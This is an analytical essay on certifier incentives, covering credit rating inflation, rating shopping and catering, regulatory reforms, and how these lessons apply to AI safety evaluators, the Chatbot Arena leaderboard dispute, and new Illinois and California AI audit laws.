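*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) attributes inflated credit ratings partly to investors who trust them. In its model, an agency studies an investment and proposes a rating to the issuer, who pays only if it decides to publish. Sophisticated investors understand that this gives the agency a reason to inflate ratings, and they ignore those they expect to be inflated. Trusting investors, who might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out, take every rating at face value. The agency inflates whenever its fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation, and the more trusting investors there are,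 the more an issuer will pay for a high rating. A certificate can therefore keep its value to the issuer for some time after well-informed people have stopped believing it.

Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it repeat business or especially large deals. They cite research by He, Qian and Strahan, who found that agencies rated the structured products of large issuers more favorably. Bolton and colleagues' model makes reputation a stronger check on agencies by assuming that, when an investment fails, investors can tell whether the agency lied or was unlucky. They admit this assumption is "somewhat extreme". An agency that can plausibly blame bad luck risks much less by lying.

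Ratings can become less accurate without anyone lying. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2010), an agency decides how much to spend on good analysts. Weak analysts sometimes mistake a bad investment for a good one, and if that investment defaults, investors abandon the agency for good. During a boom, good analysts are expensive because banks want them too. Bad investments also default less often, so mistakes are less likely to be discovered. And if fees are unusually high and likely to fall, it makes sense for the agency to profit now and repair its reputation later, when analysts are cheaper. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro conclude that ratings are least accurate in booms, although the effect weakens if booms tend to last, because the agency has more future income to protect.

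The research they cite on mortgage ratings supports the same conclusion. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that rating quality declined during the boom of 2005 to mid-2007. Griffin and Tang found that agencies mostly adjusted their models' results upward, that these adjustments grew substantially between 2003 and 2007, and that they were related to later downgrades. These findings don't show whether the cause was overwork, optimism or a wish to please clients, but all three would be worse in a boom.

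Clients can also learn things about a certifier that the public can't. An issuer usually knows how good its own bond is, so it can tell when an agency has rated it too generously. Investors see only the rating and, perhaps years later, the outcome. In a model by Frenkel that Jeon and Lovo describe, an agency uses this difference to build two reputations, one with investors for accuracy and one with issuers for leniency. Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez found that agencies gave more positive ratings to large banks and to banks likely to bring them more securities-rating business, which Jeon and Lovo see as some support for the model.

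### Honest reports that tell buyers little

Even a certifier that never lies may tell buyers little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, or in the extreme case by revealing nothing. Suppose again that product quality ranges from 0 to 1, and that the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. The certificate contains no lie for buyers to catch. If buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, every seller has to buy one. Buyers then pay 1/2, the average quality, for each certified product, and the certifier can charge the sellers almost all of that. In Strausz's model with free testing, honest measurement earns at most 1/8 per product, so the certifier can make almost four times as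 much by telling buyers nothing.

Real buyers aren't usually so harsh on uncertified products, but later work suggests the problem is more general. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner acting for society could improve matters by setting a higher standard. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, find that a profit-maximizing monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal as much as possible of what they already know, but restricts how much new data it collects about quality.

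Coarse grades give buyers less information than fine ones, but they may be more honest. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by revealing less precise information, because this limits the bribes it could collect. If the best possible result is a plain "pass", a false pass leads buyers to believe only that the product is as good as the average product that passed, so it is worth less to the seller than a false top mark on a finer scale.

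### Does competition between raters help?

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. Strausz's model suggests that splitting the work among several certifiers makes each one easier to corrupt. Bolton and colleagues found that a market with two rating agencies is less efficient than a monopoly in many of the cases they study, and always in a two-period version of their model. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but an issuer with two ratings can choose to publish only the better one. Sangiorgi and Spatt argue that competition encourages accuracy because agencies worry about how their reputations compare, but that it also lowers fees, which leaves agencies with less income to protect.

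The best-known evidence comes from the growth of Fitch, which for a long time was much smaller than Moody's and S&P. According to Jeon and Lovo's summary, Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) found that as Fitch became a serious competitor, Moody's and S&P gave corporate bonds higher ratings and their ratings became less informative. Bae, Kang and Wang later re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and ratings and disputed that competition was the cause, arguing that differences between industries could explain it. For example, Fitch might have won most of its business in industries whose ratings would have been high anyway.

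Jeon and Lovo also report a case that went the other way. A. M. Best once had a monopoly on rating insurance companies. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that when S&P entered that market, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best. This makes commercial sense if strong insurers wanted a grade that weaker ones couldn't get. If Becker and Milbourn are right, Fitch's growth had the opposite effect on corporate bond ratings. Perhaps competition helps when relying parties notice and reward strictness, and does harm when the evaluated party only needs somebody's approval. That is a reasonable guess, but the Fitch study is disputed and the insurance case involves only one entrant.

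### The honesty condition for AI evaluators

Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so suppose an evaluator has five equal clients and one of them will leave for good after a harsh report. If the evaluator's total profit is 10 a period and its discount factor is 0.9, a soft report that keeps that client is worth 20. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of being caught is at least 22 percent. With a hundred equal clients, keeping one would be worth 1, and a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. Even this is optimistic, because a client that has received one soft report will probably expect another.

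By the reasoning of Mathis and colleagues, an evaluator with plenty of other work has more reason to stay honest than a specialist that lives on AI evaluations alone. Accenture, which Anthropic engaged in September 2026, has this advantage because it earns most of its money from clients who have nothing to do with AI safety. But the advantage helps only if those clients would care about a bad evaluation. A company that hires consultants to install its payroll system may not mind that a different team misjudged an AI model. If the AI company itself gives the evaluator other work, it also has more business it can withdraw.

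The chance of being caught is probably the weakest point. If a model goes wrong after a favorable report, the evaluator can say that the company changed the model, that users did something nobody had foreseen, or that the test covered a different risk. Some of these excuses will be true. Slow discovery weakens the deterrent further, because the evaluator keeps earning until it is caught. In the illustration, if discovery takes five periods longer, the limit at p = 0.1 falls from 9 to about 5. An evaluator can also protect itself by reporting very little, such as only that a model stayed below a threshold the company chose.

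Warnings are hard to check as well. Jeon and Lovo model a new rating agency that has a limited time to prove that it is accurate. If it truthfully gives a project a bad rating, nobody funds the project, so nobody learns whether the agency was right. They conclude that truthful ratings from such a newcomer aren't credible. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a company cancels a release because of their findings. The decision may have prevented a disaster, but then there is no disaster to confirm the findings. Later tests on the same AI model, or a competitor's release of a similar one, might still confirm them.

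Fast growth can strengthen or weaken an evaluator's reason to be careful. If profits grow by 5 percent a period forever, the limit at p = 0.1 nearly doubles, from 9 to about 17, because there is more future income to protect. An evaluator that expects to share in that growth therefore has a good reason to be careful now, while one that expects the boom to end, or larger firms to take over the market, has more reason to take what profit it can. Whatever they expect, all evaluators face the problem that Bar-Isaac and Shapiro describe. AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more, so an evaluator may do worse work in a boom without intending to.

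A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fees and cares little about revenue should be less tempted to mislead. *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, a study of environmental labels, models a certifier that cares about both its own revenue and social welfare, and finds that the temptation to mislead consumers grows with the weight the certifier puts on revenue. But a nonprofit can still lose its access to unreleased AI models, and that may matter more to it than losing a fee would to a business. People who believe that their work prevents catastrophes can persuade themselves to soften one report so that they can work on the next. In the simple condition, g would then be the value they place on keeping their access.

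Donors can create a different pressure. A foundation that funds evaluators because it worries about AI may be more interested in alarming results than in reassuring ones, and an evaluator that depends on it could come to exaggerate dangers. People who rely on the evaluator's reports would then need to watch for both overstated and understated risks. A donor can also make it easier for an evaluator to report honestly by promising to keep funding it if a company shuts it out. The evaluator's staff would keep their jobs, though they would have to study the company's models from the outside.

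## Rating shopping and attempts to stop it

An issuer can get a rating that is too high even when every agency is honest. It asks several agencies what rating they would give, hires the one with the most favorable answer and doesn't disclose the others. This practice, called rating shopping, differs from rating inflation because the hired agency may sincerely believe its rating. Concern for reputation does little to prevent shopping, because the agency has done nothing that anyone could expose.

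### Why the best of several honest ratings is too high

Suppose several agencies estimate the quality of the same bond. Each makes a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, with a typical size of σ, the standard deviation. A single agency picked in advance is right on average. If the issuer gets two estimates and publishes the higher one, the published figure is the midpoint of the two plus half the gap between them. The midpoint is right on average, so the published figure is too high by half the expected gap on average. For independent errors that follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the bias is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

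Suppose the AAA tranche of the $200 million mortgage pool described earlier really needs a $30 million cushion. The agencies' estimates of the cushion have a standard deviation of $4 million, and the arranger hires whichever agency asks for the least.

| Agencies consulted | Average bias | Average cushion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $30.0 million |
| 2 | 0.56σ | $27.7 million |
| 3 | 0.85σ | $26.6 million |
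| 5 | 1.16σ | $25.3 million |

Shopping is profitable only to the extent that agencies disagree. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias from shopping is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. If every agency makes the same mistake about house prices, an arranger gains nothing by shopping, even though all the ratings are wrong.

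In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp proposed an explanation for why ratings shopping might have become a serious problem only recently, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. In their model each agency's forecast is unbiased. Agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by consulting a second one. As assets become more complex, the forecasts spread out and issuers gain more by shopping for the highest rating. Published ratings then rise without any agency lowering its standards.

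Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had consulted. If it had consulted three, they would subtract 0.85σ. But before the Dodd–Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, an underwriter could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and hide the disappointing rating (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*).

Investors can also reduce the bias from rating shopping by demanding two ratings. Suppose there are three honest agencies, and investors insist on AAA from two of them. The arranger can drop the strictest agency but must still satisfy the stricter of the other two, whose estimate is the middle one of the three. If the agencies' errors are symmetrical, the middle estimate is right on average, so the bias disappears. Investors in mortgage securities usually got two ratings, so it is doubtful that shopping among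 honest agencies could explain most of what went wrong.

### Shopping or catering?

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for shopping in 30,499 tranches of structured securities, nearly all held by CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. They reasoned that if a tranche had only one rating, other agencies might have declined to rate it as highly. If so, agencies should later have downgraded such tranches more often.

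The raw downgrade rates are the opposite of what rating shopping would predict. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8 percent of the tranches with one rating, 16.2 percent of those with two and 21.8 percent of those with three. But the groups contained different kinds of securities from different years. After adjusting for both, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that a tranche with one rating was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Among tranches that began at AAA, the difference was 13.8 points. The adjusted results fit shopping, but they deserve some caution because the adjustments reversed the direction of the difference.

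S&P had rated about 70 percent of the tranches that had only one rating. For CDOs backed by corporate debt, its model assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which let arrangers provide less protection against losses. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch, and 14 of those deals had ratings only from S&P. Still, more than 80 percent of the tranches in the sample had two or three ratings, and Benmelech and Dlugosz thought these were less prone to shopping.

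Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Investors accepted slightly lower yields when both Moody's and S&P had rated a deal. The saving on a typical deal was worth about $1.5 million, three times the usual rating fee. Yet deals with both ratings did worse, when they should have been safer if agencies had been honest and issuers had merely shopped. The odds of a formal event of default for deals with only one of the two ratings were 0.28 times those for deals with both. However, only 11 percent of the deals had a single rater, and they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

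The more convincing evidence comes from 716 CDOs with data on both agencies' assumptions. On the same deal, the two agencies' default probabilities differed by 30 percent on average and their default correlations by 57 percent. These differences should have led to AAA tranches of noticeably different sizes, yet the agencies almost always gave AAA to exactly the same tranches. They did this by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically granted 7 percent more than its own model allowed. Moody's also adjusted toward S&P, but by less.

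Economists call this catering, meaning that an agency bends its standards because it knows the issuer can go elsewhere. At both agencies, larger upward adjustments to the model's result were followed by larger downgrades, as in the earlier research by Griffin and Tang, so the adjustments evidently weren't adding useful information, such as facts about a deal that the model left out. When S&P had judged a deal's collateral riskier than Moody's had, it later downgraded the deal more than Moody's did, as if returning to its first opinion.

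The two studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the securities inside CDOs until January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010. The second study seems the better guide for the largest deals, and it points to catering. But catering depends on the issuer's ability to shop. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO rating team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

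Making issuers disclose every rating they have sought would let investors correct for shopping among honest ratings. It wouldn't help if agencies cater to issuers by bending their ratings until there is no disagreement left to disclose. Preventing catering requires stopping issuers from punishing strict agencies.

### A board that assigns the rater

In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a board, rather than the issuer, assign the agency that produces the first rating of each structured security. The issuer would still pay, but it couldn't reward a lenient agency with the next deal. It could also buy further ratings, and the assigned one would be there for comparison.

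The Senate approved the amendment, but the final Dodd–Frank Act called for a study first. According to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the law then required the SEC to set up an assignment system unless it determined that an alternative would serve investors and the public better. The SEC asked for comments in 2011, and its staff delivered the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012). The commissioners expressed no view on the report. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the staff weighed an assignment system against other ways of paying agencies and changes to an existing information-sharing rule, and recommended a roundtable. The roundtable took place in May 2013, but the SEC never created the board.

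Assigning agencies through a board did raise some real difficulties. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* asked what conflicts of interest the board would have, and whether judging agencies by their past performance would amount to interfering with their methods. Unless the board rewards performance, bad agencies get as much work as good ones. To reward it, the board has to choose a measure, and agencies will aim for that measure. With bonds that rarely default, a fair measure could also take years to produce a result. These difficulties don't show that assignment would have been worse than letting arrangers choose. The best support for assignment came later, from a randomized trial with pollution auditors in India.

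### Sharing the data and rotating the agencies

The information-sharing rule, Rule 17g-5, was a gentler remedy. Since 2010 it has required an arranger to post on a password-protected website all the information it gives the agency it hires, so that other agencies can use it to publish their own ratings. An agency that lost the business for being too strict could still publish its lower rating, and the hired agency would have to worry about looking lax.

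The rule gave agencies the means to contradict a competitor's lenient rating, but they have published very few ratings this way. Rating a complicated security takes skilled people a good deal of time, and nobody pays for an unsolicited rating. An agency that embarrasses an arranger may also find it harder to win that arranger's next deal.

In 2013, the European Union adopted a rotation rule that normally limits an agency to four years of rating new re-securitizations (bonds backed by other securitized bonds, as many CDOs were) from the same source. An agency that knows it must leave has less future business to protect by being lenient. But the issuer still picks the next agency, so it can shop again at every change, and an agency that hopes to return still has a reason to be lenient. The rule has produced little evidence about how rotation works in practice, because few re-securitizations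 were issued after the crisis and the EU later banned most new ones.

### Ratings bought by investors

An agency paid by investors doesn't need the issuer's approval, so the issuer can't shop for its ratings. The best-known American example was Egan-Jones, the small agency mentioned earlier for its tendency to upgrade high-yield bonds. In research that Griffin and colleagues summarize, Cornaggia and Cornaggia found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and slower to change than investor-paid ones, and Xia found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings of corporate bonds, especially for companies that outsiders found hard to assess.

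Xia's result is more useful for designing a system, because it suggests that an investor-paid agency can do some good without replacing the big ones. S&P kept its customers, but Egan-Jones, which didn't depend on issuers, was now publishing a second opinion on the same companies. Rule 17g-5 was meant to achieve this for structured securities, except that Egan-Jones had subscribers who paid for the work.

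In 2013, however, the SEC barred Egan-Jones for 18 months from rating asset-backed and government securities as a recognized agency, in a case over false statements about its experience. Egan-Jones also began accepting money from issuers and became a prominent rater of private loans, many of which insurance companies hold.

### Insurance regulators and private ratings

US insurers must hold capital against possible losses on their bonds, and regulators have long used credit ratings to decide how much. In 2009, after the mass downgrades, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) stopped relying on ratings for residential mortgage securities. It hired PIMCO, an investment firm, to estimate the losses on each bond under various assumptions about the housing market. BlackRock did the same for commercial mortgage securities a year later. The regulators chose the modeler and set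 its task, so no arranger could take its business elsewhere.

The method also considered the value at which each insurer carried a bond on its books. If an insurer had already written a bond down to 60 cents on the dollar, and the model predicted that 70 cents would be recovered, the insurer expected no further loss and needed little capital. The bond's rating would still have been very low, because a rating measures whether a bond will pay in full. The method made sense as a measure of expected loss, but it also greatly reduced the capital insurers had to hold when they badly wanted relief. A cautious regulator would also worry about the chance that losses would be worse than expected. Removing the issuer's influence didn't settle how strict the criteria should be, and the insurers who relied on the results had an interest in lenient ones.

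Both modelers were large bond investors, which created a different conflict of interest. But they were estimating losses on existing securities, and couldn't win a fee from an arranger by approving a new deal.

Insurers have since bought large amounts of private debt, often with ratings that only the parties and the regulators can see. Outsiders can't check these ratings against a market price or another analyst's opinion. NAIC staff compared some of them with their own assessments and found that the private ratings tended to be higher, particularly those from smaller agencies. Some agencies disputed the comparison. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, the chairman of UBS, likened insurers' use of small rating agencies to subprime ratings in 2007.

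A gap between two opinions doesn't show which is right, and the staff may have been too strict. Still, there are incentives for both shopping and catering. The borrower wants cheap credit, the insurer wants to hold less capital, and an agency that disappoints them can lose the work without outsiders noticing. Since the start of 2026, the NAIC's staff have been able to challenge individual ratings that look much too high. The borrower still chooses the agency, but the staff can now provide a second opinion from outside that relationship.

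### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

AI developers can shop for ratings with a single evaluator by submitting several versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused large developers of doing this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method for paired comparisons turns the votes into scores, so that a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64 percent of the time.

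The site let developers test unreleased models under false names and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could release the variant with the best score, and the public would never see the others.

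To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticized. They disclosed this, and the test of identical copies is easy to understand regardless of their motives.

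Arena, as the site's operator now calls itself, replied that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a shopper exploits this noise by picking the best of many scores. The margins were around 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

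Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. In their headline simulation, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but elsewhere in the same paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. New votes do remove this bias, because they are independent of the lucky results that got the variant chosen, but they come too late for anyone who read the score on launch day.

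The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was secret. Arena had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and said any developer could use it. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording hadn't made this clear. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public response left out the point that interested him most, that developers could pick their best score and withhold the rest.

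In September, LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, published a policy under which a score based on votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The rules that Arena (2026) last updated in April still let developers test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. New votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but readers still can't tell how many attempts a developer needed, or whether it kept only the variant that happened to suit the site's voters.

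Arena sees nothing wrong with the last of these, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the voters want what other users want. But Meta ranked high with a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to appeal to human judges, and released a different version to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customization clearer. Arena also said it was updating its rules to prevent such confusion.

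Leaderboard operators could also cater to developers, because they need the leading ones to take part. Singh and colleagues suspected that some problems with the leaderboard they studied had grown out of a series of concessions to large companies. They offered no direct proof, and the small academic team running the site could have made the same choices just to keep up with demand.

Developers can also shop among benchmarks. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which one scores higher on each of 20 tests. Each developer can expect to win about ten and could publish a table of only those results, in which every number is correct. A company that hires three safety evaluators and releases only the most reassuring report gains the same 0.85σ as an arranger with three rating agencies, if the evaluators' errors are independent.

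Readers of a single favorable report would therefore want to know how many evaluations the company had started. A company could announce each evaluation before it begins and later say whether the evaluator finished it, even if the findings had to stay confidential. If the company announced three evaluations and published one report, readers would at least know to ask about the other two.

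## Ratings and audits required by law

An AI company that is not required to have its models evaluated can withhold an unfavorable report. A law that makes evaluation compulsory removes this option. US regulators made bond ratings compulsory for many purposes from the 1970s onward, and their experience suggests that such a requirement can also make evaluators worse.

### Ratings as permission

In 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs), at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Over the following decades, lawmakers and regulators wrote the NRSRO designation into many other rules. Money market funds, for example, had to keep 97 percent of their securities in the top short-term rating category.

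Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that these rules allowed the agencies to begin selling issuers permission to offer their bonds to certain investors, whatever information the ratings contain. A fund that may hold only highly rated bonds needs the rating even if its managers think the agency is incompetent, so an issuer that wants the fund's money has to buy one. Partnoy, a law professor who first made this argument in 1999, calls such a rating a regulatory licence.

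A regulatory licence gives an evaluator less reason to protect its reputation. In the earlier calculation of when a certifier stays honest, it earned 10 a period and lost all of it once caught lying. If legal requirements guarantee it 6 of that 10 regardless of its reputation, it has only 4 a period to lose. With a 0.5 chance of getting caught, the largest bribe it would turn down falls from 45 to 18.

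The best evidence that the licence is worth money comes from Dominion Bond Rating Service, a Canadian agency that was already publishing ratings when the SEC recognized it in 2003. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that borrowing costs then fell for companies that Dominion had rated higher than the other recognized agencies had. Investors could already read Dominion's ratings, so they learned nothing new about the companies from the SEC's decision, but they could now use those ratings to satisfy the rules. The SEC's approval may also have made some investors think better of Dominion, which would have had a similar effect.

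Partnoy goes further and says that ratings have "little or no informational value". He points out that Enron had investment-grade ratings until shortly before its bankruptcy in 2001, and that the prices of credit default swaps (contracts that insure against default) reflected new information much faster than ratings did. The agencies' usual defense is that lower-rated bonds default more often, but Partnoy finds this unconvincing because anyone could produce such a ranking by following market prices and reading the news. However, this method works only for bonds with a useful market price, and many bonds rarely trade.

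The main objection to Partnoy's theory is that John Moody's grades already moved bond prices in 1909, long before any rule required them. Moody's and S&P had also begun charging issuers by 1974, so the NRSRO rule can't be why issuers started to pay. Partnoy accepts that ratings once had a market without regulation, but says it was small and not very profitable. By 2015 Moody's had an operating margin of 42 percent, higher than the average in any sector of the US economy. Big agencies might earn such margins because investors everywhere know their rating scales, so we can't infer from high profits how much of a rating's value comes from regulation. The theory seems most convincing as an explanation of why the agencies kept their customers after 2008, when the damage to their reputations should have driven many away.

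### Taking the licence away

Section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act required federal regulators to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of credit risk. Bank regulators did this fairly thoroughly. A bank that buys a bond must now judge for itself whether the issuer can repay. It may look at ratings but must also consider and document other evidence. The SEC gave the boards of money market funds a similar duty.

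References to credit ratings survived elsewhere. Partnoy found that federal loans for highway projects still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies, and that in 2016 the Federal Communications Commission wrote a new rule with a minimum rating of BBB-. Dodd–Frank didn't change state law, and many investors had written minimum ratings into their own policies. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, tightened its policy in late 2015 so that only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch counted.

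Partnoy calls this "stickiness," meaning that a measure is hard to give up once people have organized their work around it. This probably describes a county treasurer with an old investment policy. CalPERS, however, chose to rely more heavily on the three agencies five years after Dodd–Frank. Perhaps its managers found ratings informative. They may also have wanted a simple limit that everyone understood, which a letter grade provides even if it isn't the most accurate measure.

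### The agencies refuse to be liable

Congress also intended Dodd–Frank to make the agencies liable for careless ratings. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an expert, such as an accountant, over a false statement that appears in a prospectus with the expert's consent. The expert can escape liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Congress repealed an SEC rule that had exempted NRSROs from this liability.

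The agencies had threatened to stop providing ratings if this happened. In July 2010 they refused to let issuers put their ratings in prospectuses. For asset-backed securities, which include bonds backed by car loans, SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose any rating the sale depended on, so issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent. Some companies said they could no longer raise money through registered offerings.

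The SEC gave in on 22 July, the day after President Obama signed Dodd–Frank, when its staff told Ford's car-loan business that it could leave the ratings out of its prospectus. The permission was due to expire in January 2011, but the SEC extended it. Agencies went on rating the bonds, but section 11 didn't apply to the ratings because they weren't in the prospectus.

Partnoy accuses the SEC of flouting the will of Congress. The SEC feared that part of the asset-backed market would stop working, and he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if the SEC had held out. The market might have shrunk, or one agency might have accepted liability to win business from the others. The agencies had their power because a federal rule required issuers to include ratings in the prospectus. Without that rule, the agencies' refusal would have inconvenienced issuers but couldn't have stopped them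 from selling.

The agencies could have refused even if they thought their ratings had value, because the fee for a rating is tiny compared with what investors can lose on the bond, and a forecast that turns out badly is easy to call careless afterwards. De Bruyne (2015) concludes that civil liability is still the best way to make agencies accurate, and that the debate should move on to what kind of liability to impose, including whether to cap it. Courts in some countries have become more willing to hold agencies liable. In 2012 an Australian court accepted for the first time that a rating agency can owe a duty of care to investors with whom it has no contract.

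More legal pressure on evaluators can also do harm. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, whom Partnoy cites, found that after Dodd–Frank the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. One explanation is that closer regulation made the agencies defensive. Partnoy doubts this, and the effect of a single reform is hard to isolate. But if the explanation is correct, an evaluator that fears lawsuits may protect itself by rating everything low, which is no more useful to a relying party than rating everything high.

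Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that if an AI system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm, it is almost entirely unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is responsible. It warns that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field and makes their work hard to insure. A catastrophe could cause damage many times greater than any evaluator's assets, so unlimited liability would probably deter carelessness little more than liability with a high cap. It would also frighten off careful evaluators along with careless ones.

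### Examiners who don't name the agency

Dodd–Frank also created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC, whose staff must examine every NRSRO at least once a year. Partnoy reviewed the findings the staff published in December 2015. One of the larger agencies had used incorrect methods for structured securities on "numerous occasions". Another had issued several ratings that differed from its own model's results without properly recording the reasons. The examiners also described analysts who learned of errors in many of the outside models they used but didn't work out how the errors affected their ratings.

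The examiners were finding real faults, some similar to those that preceded the crisis. But they disciplined nobody, and they didn't say in their public reports which agency was responsible for each fault. Partnoy asked for the names under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC refused. An investor who read the report would have learned that at least one big agency was making serious mistakes, but not whose ratings to distrust.

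The office can't bring enforcement cases itself, though other parts of the SEC can. In November 2022 the SEC announced that S&P would pay about $20 million to settle charges that its sales staff had pressured its analysts over the rating of a mortgage security. The SEC now enforces the separation between selling ratings and deciding them, which it hardly did before 2007. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show whether ratings have become more accurate.

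### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state House had passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but neither state requires audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

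The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor every year from January 2028 if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it earned over $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, with an explanation of the redactions.

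The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with its duties under the main section of the law, which include writing a safety framework and following it. The company decides the framework's contents, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company with a weak framework fully complied. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and a conscientious auditor could use that assessment to say more.

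The company chooses the auditor and pays it. The audit provisions don't let any state agency approve auditors or remove bad ones. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to have an independent audit, and might argue in court that a sham audit doesn't count. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

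The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the company may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for secrets that would help an attacker, but they could make it hard for the auditor to defend a critical finding later or for anyone else to check its work. Some of the terms were negotiated with the industry. The X Radio, an Illinois station, reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

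### California designates evaluators

In September 2026 California adopted a law about AI evaluators, SB 813, that doesn't require anyone to use them. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risks. The office of state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

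The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Every year the IVO must report changes in its methods and in any funding that bears on its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation that cover, among other things, conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

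| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an evaluation | Large developers of advanced AI, yearly from 2028 | Nobody |
| Who may evaluate | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organization that the state has designated |
| Who pays | The developer | The assessed company may pay |
| Who can disqualify an evaluator | No state agency has an express power to do so | The Government Operations Agency, under procedures due by 2028 |

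A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether to make the developers of the most powerful systems accept embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

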